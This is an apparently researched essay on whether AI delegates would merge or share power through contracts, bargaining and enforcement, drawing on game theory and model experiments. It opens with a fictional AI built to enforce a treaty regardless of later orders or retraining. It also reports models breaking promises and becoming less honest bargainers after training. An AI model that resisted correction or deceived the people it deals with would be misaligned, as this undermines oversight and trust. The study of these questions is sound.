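In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, rival American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* imagines it limiting one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, with a robotic police force to deal with violations. Unlike in Dai's merger, the two AIs keep their own goals and Consensus-1 only polices the division, though the world would still have a singleton if nobody could overrule Consensus-1.

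### Contracts with an outside enforcer

Experiments with current models show how much agents gain from reliable enforcement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same language model start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player uses a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue. Each gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. Both players can reach the goal without help on 20 of the 80 boards, only one can on 40, and neither can on 20.

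In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises. Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, software turned the agreement into a list of squares and made the payments automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where each needed the other's help, both finished 79% of the time, up from 61%.

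A contract in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted during play, reduced this to 46%. Players with these contracts made fewer additional trades and often cited the contract as their reason for refusing one, even when the contract didn't cover everything they needed.

Enforceable deals can be very unequal, as the folk theorem would suggest. On boards where only one player needed help, the automatic contracts raised that player's score by 68% and didn't significantly change the stronger player's. When players instead negotiated over sharing their final points, 39% of the contracts on these boards gave points to only one side.

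Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other arrangements, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. Six models averaged 7% with no such arrangement, 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly and 80% with enforced contracts. They averaged about 70% with a *mediator*, a third party that decides for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. The agents proposed and voted on the mediator's rules themselves, so the mediator test is the closest of these experiments to a jointly built successor.

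In both studies, though, the researchers supplied the enforcement, so the agents never had to check whether the software or the mediator would work as described. The results show that agents gain from a trustworthy enforcer, but not that they could create one. Wyse and colleagues also mostly ran each board only once for each combination of model and contract type, and never paired different models.

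### The last two blocs

Groups of delegates could use a court, a company or a larger bloc as their enforcer, but once only two blocs were left, there would be no outsider to enforce a merger between them. Merging might even stop at three blocs, A, B and C. If C verified a merger between A and B, it would help create a rival larger than itself, so it might refuse or insist on joining.

Dai raised this problem only for minds that rewrite their own goals. Two blocs that build a successor together can both watch the construction, so they don't need a third party to verify that part. Each would still need to confirm that the other had handed everything over.

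The difficulty that Krier concedes about political power also applies here. The *political Coase theorem* is the idea that rulers and citizens would bargain their way to efficient arrangements, just as neighbours might. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that it fails because rulers can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose a ruler makes £100 a year from a monopoly that costs the citizens £150. If they paid the ruler £120 a year to abolish it, everyone would be better off. But the ruler could take the money and keep the monopoly, and no court could intervene. If the ruler instead gave up power in return for the payments, the citizens could stop paying.

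A merged agent with no rivals would be in the ruler's position. If it had promised its members a share of its resources or a right to leave, they could not force it to keep its word. Dai's proposal avoids this problem only if the builders can put the promise into the agent's goal so that it keeps the promise willingly, which nobody can do with a human ruler. The builders would also need to be sure that the goal would never change, especially in the final merger, because no other bloc would be left to help them if they were wrong.

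## How a merged agent would weigh its members' goals

Anyone who builds a merged agent must first decide how much each member's goal will count. Dai proposed a weighted average of the goals, as do most people who write about merging. The usual justification is a theorem from welfare economics, but the theorem assumes that the members agree about the facts, and it doesn't determine the weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

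The economist John Harsanyi meant to put utilitarian ethics on a firmer basis with a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), but it applies equally well to a machine that acts for several people. The theorem assumes that the members and the joint agent all rank gambles by expected utility. It also requires the agent to respect unanimity, so if every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, the agent must too, and if some member also finds it better, the agent must prefer it. When everyone shares the same beliefs about probabilities, the agent's utility for any outcome must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with the same weights for every decision. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but others have since proved the result in several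 ways.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Its main step, adapted to Ana and Ben, compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives each of them a present and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Ana a present and tails gives only Ben one. Each has a 50% chance of a present either way, so if they care only about their own presents, both are indifferent between the tosses, and the joint agent must be too. If it scores "no presents" at zero, half its score for "both" must equal half its score for "only Ana" plus half its score for "only Ben". Its score for "both" is therefore the sum of its scores for "only Ana" and "only Ben".

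The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so the weight on a member's goals is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of each member's function. If Ana's delegate recorded her utility in pence and Ben's recorded his in pounds, equal weights would make Ana's goals count a hundred times as much as Ben's.

AI researchers often use the theorem to argue that an AI serving many people should add up their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the theorem as an ideal.

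### When the larger weight takes everything

In the earlier contest over 100 units, no weights make a 60–40 split the merged agent's single best choice. If the agent weights A's units at 0.6 and B's at 0.4, it would spend everything on A's goal, because that scores 60 and the 60–40 split scores only 52. B also gets nothing when the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. At equal weights every division scores 50, so the result depends on whatever tie-breaking rule the builders included.

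Dai noticed this problem soon after proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives the example of one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe is turned into the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. A successor that adds the two scores will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the worse odds can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It might accept a successor that chose between the goals by tossing a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an agent that standard decision theory would class as irrational.

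The members could avoid this by writing *fixed shares* into the founding terms, so that the successor must spend 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's. They would keep any gains from managing the pool together. But the successor would be closer to two agents with a common manager than to one agent with one goal. The terms would also need another rule for anything that can't be divided.

They could also draw the weights at random, once, before switching the successor on. If A has a 60% chance of getting all the weight, A can expect 60 units on average and B 40. Agents that value every unit equally would lose nothing, but most people would hate the draw because a 40% chance of everything is worth much less to them than a guaranteed 40%. The draw must also bind the loser, who could otherwise reject the result, just as a country that lost a dice roll could still go to war.

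*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests adjusting the members' utility functions slightly, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. For instance, *x* units could score *x* − *x*²/1000. Equal weights then give a 50–50 split, and weights of about 0.511 and 0.489 give 60–40. But weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still give A everything, so a member that negotiated only over weights could badly misjudge its share.

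The problem is less severe if the members' goals already have diminishing returns. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of people who want one immortal copy of themselves and have little use for the rest of the universe. A weighted sum will usually leave room for such goals because they take so little from anyone else. Tomasik describes the opposite case too, an agent that thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, though Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

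### When members disagree about the facts

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens to Harsanyi's result when the members have different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

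An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy to the even split. It is in effect a bet between them on the cake's color.

A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one-third, Bob gets the whole cake. Anywhere in between, the robot cuts the cake in half.

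Critch and Russell proved that an efficient agent must do two things differently. It must use each member's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that member. It must also shift the weights as it makes observations, by this rule:

current weight is proportional to starting weight × the probability that the member's beliefs gave to the observations so far.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice now has 90% of the total and gets the cake. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and their relative weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

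Using each member's own beliefs also solves another of Dai's puzzles. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each values its contents at 3. Trying a combination uses up a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. On its own, each AI would try its combination, because it expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and try neither. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. An agent that followed Critch and Russell's rule could try both combinations.

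### The principal who turns out to be wrong

Small disagreements can shift a lot of weight between members if they persist. Suppose Ana's and Ben's merged agent starts with equal weights and observes a long series of events. Ana thinks each event has a 60% chance of happening, Ben thinks 40%, and Ana is right. After ten events, of which six happen, Ana has 69% of the weight. After a hundred, of which sixty happen, she has more than 99.9%.

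Ben has then lost nearly all his influence over everything the agent decides, including matters on which he was never wrong. He accepted the rule because he expected it to favour him. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled, and someone in Ben's position would have a strong reason to leave.

It's also debatable whether Alice and Bob's agreement deserves respect, since they can't both be right about the cake. Their bet gives one person the whole cake, which is worth 30 in total, while sharing it is worth 40. If red and green were equally likely, each could expect only 15 from the bet. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, because people agree on a policy only because they disagree about other things. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) questions whether such agreement is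 meaningful and proposes a narrower unanimity rule. An agent built on such a rule could refuse to settle the bet, but Alice and Bob would then both think they were missing a good deal.

Delegates might not disagree this much. Critch and Russell assume that each member knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Tomasik expects very rational agents to treat one another's beliefs as evidence and largely converge, in which case the weights would hardly change. Delegates that run on the same model and read the same news would probably converge even sooner, unless their makers had told them to act on their principals' beliefs instead of their own. Critch adds that a member might accept a smaller weight in exchange for another's evidence, so a member with better information could gain influence before the merger as well as after it.

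### How bargaining sets the starting weights

Efficiency alone doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that an agent that serves one member and ignores the other can be efficient, but the ignored member would never agree to it. What each member will agree to depends on its *fallback*, the score it can expect without a deal.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out the standard theory for two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Nash required that the deal leave no Pareto improvement and that it treat the two alike if their situations are symmetrical. Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway must also make no difference. The only deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximises

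(A's score − A's fallback) × (B's score − B's fallback).

If B's delegate switched from pounds to pence, every product would be a hundred times larger, but the same deal would still have the largest one. Nash's rule therefore avoids the problem of arbitrary units.

If Ben pays *p* pounds for Ana's driveway, Ana gains *p* − 3 and Ben gains 8 − *p*. The product of their gains is largest at £5.50, where each gains £2.50. If another commuter offered Ana £5, her fallback would improve by £2 and the price to Ben would rise to £6.50. In the conflict over 100 units, where A and B could expect 48 and 32 from fighting, Nash's rule gives them 58 and 42, which is slightly better for B than the 60–40 division in the values handshake.

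Bargainers who dislike risk do worse. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in which one agent values every slice of a pie equally and the other is risk-averse. Nash's rule gives the risk-neutral agent two-thirds of the pie. A rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, which leaves the risk-neutral agent with 62% of the pie. Patience also helps in models where the agents take turns making offers and each delay leaves them worse off. A rich principal can usually tolerate more risk and delay than a poor one.

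Real delegates may not bargain as Nash assumed. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), the usual approaches to AI negotiation produce deals that fall well short of efficient. In Anthropic's office marketplace, the stronger model got better prices, so bargaining skill was not equal. Members may also exaggerate how good their fallbacks are, because others can't check their private information.

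### Threats

Nash's 1950 model assumed that neither side could affect the other without consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include them. In the version that *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes, each side commits to a threat, learns the other's threat and then makes a demand. If the demands are incompatible, both sides carry out their threats.

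Suppose A and B would each have 30 units without a deal. They would then divide the 100 units equally. Now suppose A threatens to attack if the talks fail. An attack would leave A with 25 units and B with 5, so Nash's rule gives A 60 and B 40. The threat raises A's share because an attack would hurt B more than A, even though A never carries it out. Two merging delegates could therefore end up with unequal weights even if neither produced more or argued better.

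*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes a partial defence against extortion. A principal could make their delegate care as much about preventing some otherwise harmless act as about preventing real harm. An extorter could then threaten the harmless act instead, and would do no real damage if the talks failed. This works only if the extorter believes the delegate cares equally about both. It doesn't improve the delegate's bargaining position, because the delegate gives in to the new threat as readily as to the old one.

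### Equal delegates with unequal resources

Tomasik concludes that "compromise bargains are necessarily weighted by power", even if people would prefer everyone to have an equal say. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side scores total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, so the expected scores from fighting are 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. Both sides can do better by compromising, because some changes matter a lot to one and little to the other. Nash's bargaining rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

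A merged agent would choose that compromise if it gave the ecologists a weight of about 0.6 and the welfarists about 0.4. The more powerful side gets more weight here, but the weights are less lopsided than the odds of victory. Tomasik adds that a weak side can gain leverage if it has something to offer. If staples could hold paperclips inside them, an AI that wanted staples could offer to include some paperclips in return for more resources.

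Personal delegates could be equally capable and still get very different weights. Suppose Ana has 80 units of resources and Ben has 20, and their delegates run on the same model. Merging would turn their combined 100 units into 110. Suppose also that each principal's score goes up by the same amount every time their resources double. A merged agent with fixed weights will then divide the 110 units in proportion to those weights.

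| Ana's weight | Ana gets | Ben gets | Better off than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55 | 55 | Only Ben |
| 0.73 | 80 | 30 | Only Ben |
| 0.77 | 85 | 25 | Both |
| 0.82 | 90 | 20 | Only Ana |

Nash's rule picks the third row. Equal weights would take 25 units from Ana, so her delegate would refuse to merge on those terms, even if Ben had a better delegate. The delegates could agree to equal weights only if Ana wanted to give away some of her wealth or Ben had something else to offer her.

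Anyone who wanted equal weights would therefore have to impose them. A government could redistribute resources before the delegates started to bargain. It could also forbid mergers with unequal weights, though Ana could then refuse to merge. Or it could change what happens if the talks fail, for example by threatening to hold a lottery that gives each delegate an equal chance of controlling the whole pool. Ana's and Ben's fallbacks would then be equal, and so would their weights under Nash's rule. But only a body with power over every delegate's resources could make such a threat believable, and that body would already be close to a singleton.

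## Self-regarding values and private information as barriers to merging

A merged agent can weigh Ana's goals against Ben's only if it knows what those goals are, and two things could make this difficult. Much of what people want concerns their own lives, and those goals may be hard to hand over to an agent that also serves somebody else. People also know things about their own wants that nobody else can check.

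### Replacing "my" with a name

An *indexical value* refers to its holder, such as "my survival" or "my child's welfare". If Ana's and Ben's delegates both recorded the goal "my child's welfare", they would be trying to help different children. Philosophers also call such values *agent-relative*. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a moral theory is agent-relative if it gives different people different aims, and agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims.

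In 1979 the philosopher John Perry argued that no name or description can fully replace "I". Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but that belief didn't lead him to check his own trolley. David Lewis made a similar point that year by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each could still be unsure which of the two he is.

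Ana therefore needs to know that she is Ana before she can act on her own behalf, while an agent acting for her needs to know only who Ana is. The agent can replace "my child's welfare" with "the welfare of Ana's daughter", do the same for Ben's son, and pursue both. Personal delegates already depend on this, because Ana's delegate serves Ana rather than itself. One reader of Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* observed that an agent can easily care about a particular individual without being that individual.

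Agent-relative aims can even be a reason to merge. Parfit imagined two parents who can't communicate. Each can either give their own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give the other child a bigger one. If both parents put their own child first, both children get less than if neither had. A merged agent that cared about both children would choose the bigger benefits.

Dai's post also suggests that selfish AIs would rewrite their own goals. Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Such an AI would expect its values to keep shifting, so it would stop this by writing a fixed description of whom it cares about into its goal. Dai is less sure about people, who might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and go back to caring about everyone.

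### Values that a name doesn't settle

Some people think there are things they must not do themselves, even to stop others from doing worse. Suppose Ana refuses to lie, even to prevent two lies by other people. A merged agent can easily satisfy the goal "Ana doesn't lie", since it does all the talking. If that seems like cheating, the agent could count its own lies as hers. But if it just tries to minimize lies, it will tell one to prevent two, which Ana rules out. The founding terms could forbid the agent to lie at all, but then it couldn't lie for Ben.

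A merged agent with forty members would have to obey everyone's prohibitions, and some would clash. One member might think it wrong ever to betray a confidence, and another might think it wrong to conceal a crime. This is an obstacle for people with strict principles, but only if they regard the merged agent's acts as their own. For example, someone who would never bluff themselves may be happy to hire an estate agent who does.

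A name also fails when it fits more than one person. Dai's discussion with readers of the post includes the case of an egoist who is about to be copied. After the copying, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, but a copy that cares only about itself will take the one. The phrase "the egoist's pleasure" doesn't specify which copy's pleasure counts. This matters more for software, which is easy to copy, than for Ana. The egoist would also have a reason to agree to a rule before the copying, when there aren't yet two copies with different interests.

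Ana's future selves raise a milder version of the problem, because "now" is indexical too. Suppose she cares twice as much about the coming year as about any later one. If the builders record "the coming year" as 2027, the merged agent will spend heavily on her in 2027, and in 2028 she will wish it hadn't. If they leave the phrase as it is, the agent will keep changing its plans as the years pass. The builders can write down either goal, but they have to choose whether to serve Ana's current preferences or her later ones.

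Other goods are valuable only because other people have less of them. If Ana and Ben both want the most expensive car on the street, a merged agent can record both wishes by name but can't grant both. Merging might still save them money. If each would spend £5,000 on a better car and their ranking would stay the same, both would prefer an agent that bought neither upgrade. Together they could also outrank a third neighbour left out of the merger. Outranking outsiders is a reason for small mergers but not for a final one that includes everyone, because no outsiders would remain.

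The wish to have an agent of one's own is harder to accommodate, because merging itself defeats it. The builders can specify that "Ana has a delegate that answers only to her", but the merged agent can grant this only by releasing her from the merger. In the earlier example of joint production, merging gave A 6 extra units and B 4. If B's principal valued having a separate delegate at 5 units, B would refuse to merge, though it might accept if the gain were larger. The merged agent could also merely appear to satisfy the wish, by giving each person a friendly assistant with its own name and voice while all the assistants pursued the same compromise.

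Self-regard by itself is therefore a weak barrier to merging. Strict principles and the wish for a separate agent are stronger, but they protect a division of power only if enough people hold them and won't trade them away.

### Why private information blocks good deals

Traders sometimes miss deals because of private information, and Dai listed these missed deals among the losses that a merger would reduce. But the parties must first agree on terms, and at that stage each can still exaggerate how well it would do alone.

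Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how serious this problem is for a single sale. A seller owns an indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows what it is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, each could lie anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap. If both sides bargain in their own interest, no procedure can do all of the following:

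- complete the sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does
- leave both sides willing to take part, whatever their own values are
- work without money from outside

This covers every form of bargaining, from haggling to sealed bids. Whatever the rules are, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then impose the outcome they would have reached under those rules. Neither side would gain by lying, so it is enough to study procedures that give neither side a reason to lie.

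Suppose Ana's cost of lending her driveway is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £12, and so is its value to Ben. Ben's value exceeds Ana's cost half the time, by an average of £4. Perfect bargaining would therefore gain them £2 a day on average, or 1/6 of the range.

They can't get all of it, because each needs a reason to be honest about what the driveway is worth to them. If it is worth £10 to Ben, he could pretend that it's worth £7 and hope to pay less. To keep him honest, the procedure must leave him at least as well off as he would be if he pretended. For this to hold at every value he might have, Ben must gain £2 on average, and so must Ana. But they have only £2 to share, so an outsider would have to add another £2 a day.

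Without the subsidy, the best workable procedure completes a sale only when Ben's value exceeds Ana's by at least a quarter of the range, or £3. That happens 9/32 of the time. The average gain falls to 9/64 of the range, or about £1.69.

A simple game achieves this. Ana and Ben each name a price at the same time, and if Ben's is at least as high as Ana's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, Ana asks for two-thirds of her cost plus £3, and Ben offers two-thirds of his value plus £1. With Ana's original cost of £3 and Ben's original value of £8, Ana asks for £5, Ben offers £6.33, and they trade at £5.67. If Ben's value were only £5, he would offer £4.33 and they would not trade, missing a gain of £2.

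The theorem doesn't cover every case. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) notes that the loss can disappear if the two sides' information is correlated or if they already share ownership, and that it shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers. But a merger of forty delegates isn't much like such a market, because all forty must accept the same deal. It is closer to forty neighbours paying for a park, which is a public good. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention that Laffont and Maskin found a similar conflict for public goods.

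Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016), in *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, found another exception. The loss doesn't arise if both sides' values come from hidden investments made before bargaining, because nobody would invest to acquire a value at which they expect no trade. This might apply to the delegates of two companies, but not to Ana's delegate, because her dislike of the car outside her window didn't come from an investment.

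Where the loss does arise, it seems to favour separate delegates. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the theorem and showed that, under certain assumptions about preferences, the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo, which before a merger is divided power.

### Readable delegates and unreadable principals

Mutual inspection might solve the problem by exposing the hidden facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, modelled agents that reveal their private information only to others that will reveal theirs and carry out an agreed deal. They proved that such agents can make any efficient outcome stable, even in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, if each side expects at least as much from that outcome as it could get while the others punished it.

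The agents set conditions on disclosure because revealing one fact often reveals another. For example, suppose two countries are close to war over territory. One could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. It refuses, and this can lead to a war that both would have made concessions to avoid. The country could safely admit the inspectors if its rival were already bound not to attack the weak point.

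DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other in full and report back only the decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets.

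Even a perfect box would contain only the delegates, so their principals could still lie to them. Ana can tell her delegate that the car bothers her as much as losing £6, when the true figure is £3, and the delegate will then report £6 in good faith. The theorem still applies because Ana and Ben are still the real traders, and instructing a transparent delegate is another way for them to bargain.

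Ana may not know her true minimum. Krier argues that much of what people want is tacit and emerges only through their choices. A delegate that had watched Ana choose for years might know her minimum better than she does. Inspecting that delegate would reveal a lot about her, so Ana has a reason to refuse the inspection or to limit what the delegate learns.

### Ignorant delegates and altered goals

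Withholding private information from a delegate makes it less useful. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but the seller's agent could use it to demand more.

One study tested ten recent models under different disclosure rules. In one auction, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. When the agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains. When they knew the exact figures, it achieved only 64%, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. When pairs of agents swapped two kinds of goods, knowing the exact figures hurt GPT-6 Sol but helped Claude Sonnet 5. With ten kinds of goods, knowing them helped nine of the ten models,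 probably because good swaps were harder to find.

Another of these tests supports Dai's argument for merging. The researchers gave exact values to a mediator that looked for the largest total gain, and both sides could refuse its proposals. The results were close to perfect, although agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better when they had less information. Information that causes trouble between rivals can therefore help an agent pursuing a common goal. However, the researchers supplied the true values, so neither side had a chance to lie to the mediator.

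Ignorance can also help both sides at once. In an example adapted from Schottmüller, Ben's delegate learns only whether the driveway is worth more than £4 to him, and Ana's learns only whether her cost is below £8. They trade at £6 if both answers are yes.

| What each side knows | How often they trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both exact values | 1/2 | £2.00 |
| Only its own exact value | 9/32 | £1.69 |
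| Only whether its own value passes the threshold | 4/9 | £1.78 |

The delegates sometimes make a bad trade, for example when Ben's value is £5 and Ana's cost is £7, but they miss fewer good ones. With finer categories, Schottmüller's traders got up to 97.5% of the possible gain. This works only if Ben doesn't know his exact value either, or can't influence what his delegate learns. If he knew it was £5, he would rather have the delegate believe it was below £4 than pay £6.

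A principal might also change what the delegate wants. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion of its own goals, because it changes how the others respond. If Ana's delegate really treated the car as a £5 nuisance instead of a £3 one, Nash's bargaining rule would set the price at £6.50 instead of £5.50. Inspection makes this more effective than an ordinary bluff, because Ben's delegate can confirm that the goal is real. But Ben can do the same. If Ana adds £3 to her figure and Ben takes £3 off his, hers becomes £6 and his £5, so they don't trade.

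In a merger, the damage would last, because the merged agent would still act on Ana's inflated figure of £5. It would keep Ben's car off her driveway on days when the space was worth £4 to him, even though letting him use it would really cost her only £3.

Developers might distort delegates in a similar way even if no principal asks them to. *Used Car Salesbots? (2026)* reports that training language models to bargain for their own gain made them stronger but less honest bargainers. Training buyers and sellers together reduced their total gain below what untrained agents achieved.

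### Proofs and suspicious silences

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Krier suggests that delegates could use such proofs to communicate preferences without exposing the data behind them. These proofs are already fast for simple facts. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system that lets one agent prove to another that a number is below a limit. Making the proof took 6.2 milliseconds, and checking it took 1 millisecond. Proving that a given language model produced a given output is much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes for each pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and handles only models of up to 13 billion parameters.

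But Gopalakrishna points out that the proof covers only the number the agent committed to, which may be false. The proposed remedy is a secure chip that certifies that a particular program read the number from its official source. This could work for a bank balance or a rental contract, but there is no official record of how much Ana dislikes a stranger's car.

People who can prove the facts may disclose them without any inspection. Suppose the driveway is worth £4, £8 or £12 to Ben, and he has documents showing which. If the figure is £4, he will show them to get a low price. Ana will then assume that if he shows nothing, the figure is £8 or £12, so he will also show them if it's £8. If he still shows nothing, Ana can infer that the figure is £12. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Grossman and Milgrom each proved versions of it in 1981.

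Unravelling can fail if Ben might have no documents and can't prove that he has none, because his silence may then mean only that he has nothing to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces (2019)* identifies this pattern across several models. A principal who keeps a delegate ignorant gives it the same excuse for staying silent.

Unravelling can also fail if disclosure would leave Ben with no gain. If Ana can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows that the driveway is worth £4 to him, she will charge £4. He then has no reason to show the documents, so the unravelling never starts. *From Design to Disclosure (2024)* analyses such situations. Conditional disclosure would help, because Ben's delegate could wait to reveal the figure until Ana's had committed to sharing the gain.

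### What more capable delegates would change

More capable delegates would weaken most of these obstacles, because they could describe self-regarding goals more precisely, prove more facts and build better secure boxes. But none of this would change Ana's principles or her wish for an agent of her own.

What people know about themselves will probably also stay private for longer than what their delegates know, because improving a delegate doesn't make its principal easier to predict. But it might not stay private forever. If other people's agents could predict Ana's minimum price from her purchases and her neighbours' prices, she would have little private information left and would have lost much of her bargaining power.

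Even while it lasts, private information mostly blocks deals with small gains. Under the best procedure, Ana and Ben miss only trades worth less than £3. If everyone knew that the driveway was worth between £20 and £32 to Ben, his range would lie entirely above Ana's, and any price from £12 to £20 would suit them both whatever their exact values were. Similarly, delegates would still merge if the gains were much larger than anything they could plausibly be hiding. Private information may therefore keep power divided when the gains from merging are modest, but it does little to prevent a merger when they are very large.

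## Trade or integration: the theory of the firm applied to delegates

Dai's 2008 comparison of trading and merging drew on the economics of companies, which face the same choice. A carmaker, for example, can buy tyres from a supplier or buy the supplier itself. For nearly ninety years, economists have studied when each option makes sense, and their answers depend on costs that AI is likely to change.

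### Why firms exist

Ronald Coase, whose work on private bargaining inspired Krier, asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if prices coordinate the whole economy, as economists said they did. He pointed out that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because a manager orders it, not because relative wages have changed.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee accepts a wage and agrees to obey the employer "within certain limits". This helps most when the employer will need work done over a long period but can't yet say exactly what the work will be. A firm grows as long as organising one more transaction internally costs less than making it on the market.

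Suppose bargaining over the driveway costs Ana and Ben £2 a day in time and effort, and having one agent manage it for both would cost £3. They would trade, and would still trade if AI cut these costs to 20p and 30p. But if AI cut them to 20p and 10p, merging would be cheaper. AI lowers both the cost of trading and the cost of managing a large organisation, so we can't tell from Coase's theory alone whether delegates will stay separate. In the last case, though, merging would save only 10p a day, and Ana might happily pay that to keep a delegate of her own.

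Coase noticed that a sales tax can make firms larger, because it applies to a sale between two firms but not to the same transfer inside one. Meta's plan to take a cut of its agents' transactions could similarly encourage delegates to merge if merging let them avoid the fee.

### Hold-up and ownership

Oliver Williamson argued that trades can be risky because people can't foresee everything and some will exploit whatever a contract leaves out (summarised in *Redrawing the AI Map*, 2026). The risk is greatest when one side has invested in something worth little outside the relationship.

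Suppose Ben buys an electric car. A charger in Ana's driveway would cost him £600 and save him £1,000 in charging fees. Once he has installed it, Ana can threaten to stop renting him the space. If they then split the £1,000 equally, Ben gets £500, which is less than he spent. Ben expects this, so he doesn't install the charger, and they miss a joint gain of £400. Economists call this problem *hold-up*.

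A contract that fixed the rent for the life of the charger would solve it, but some contracts can't cover everything that matters. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power company that wants to build a plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If ash turns out to be the problem ten years later, the mine's owner can supply coal full of ash without breaking the contract, and can charge a high price to switch to purer coal. Fearing this, the company may build halfway between several mines instead, and pay more for transport.

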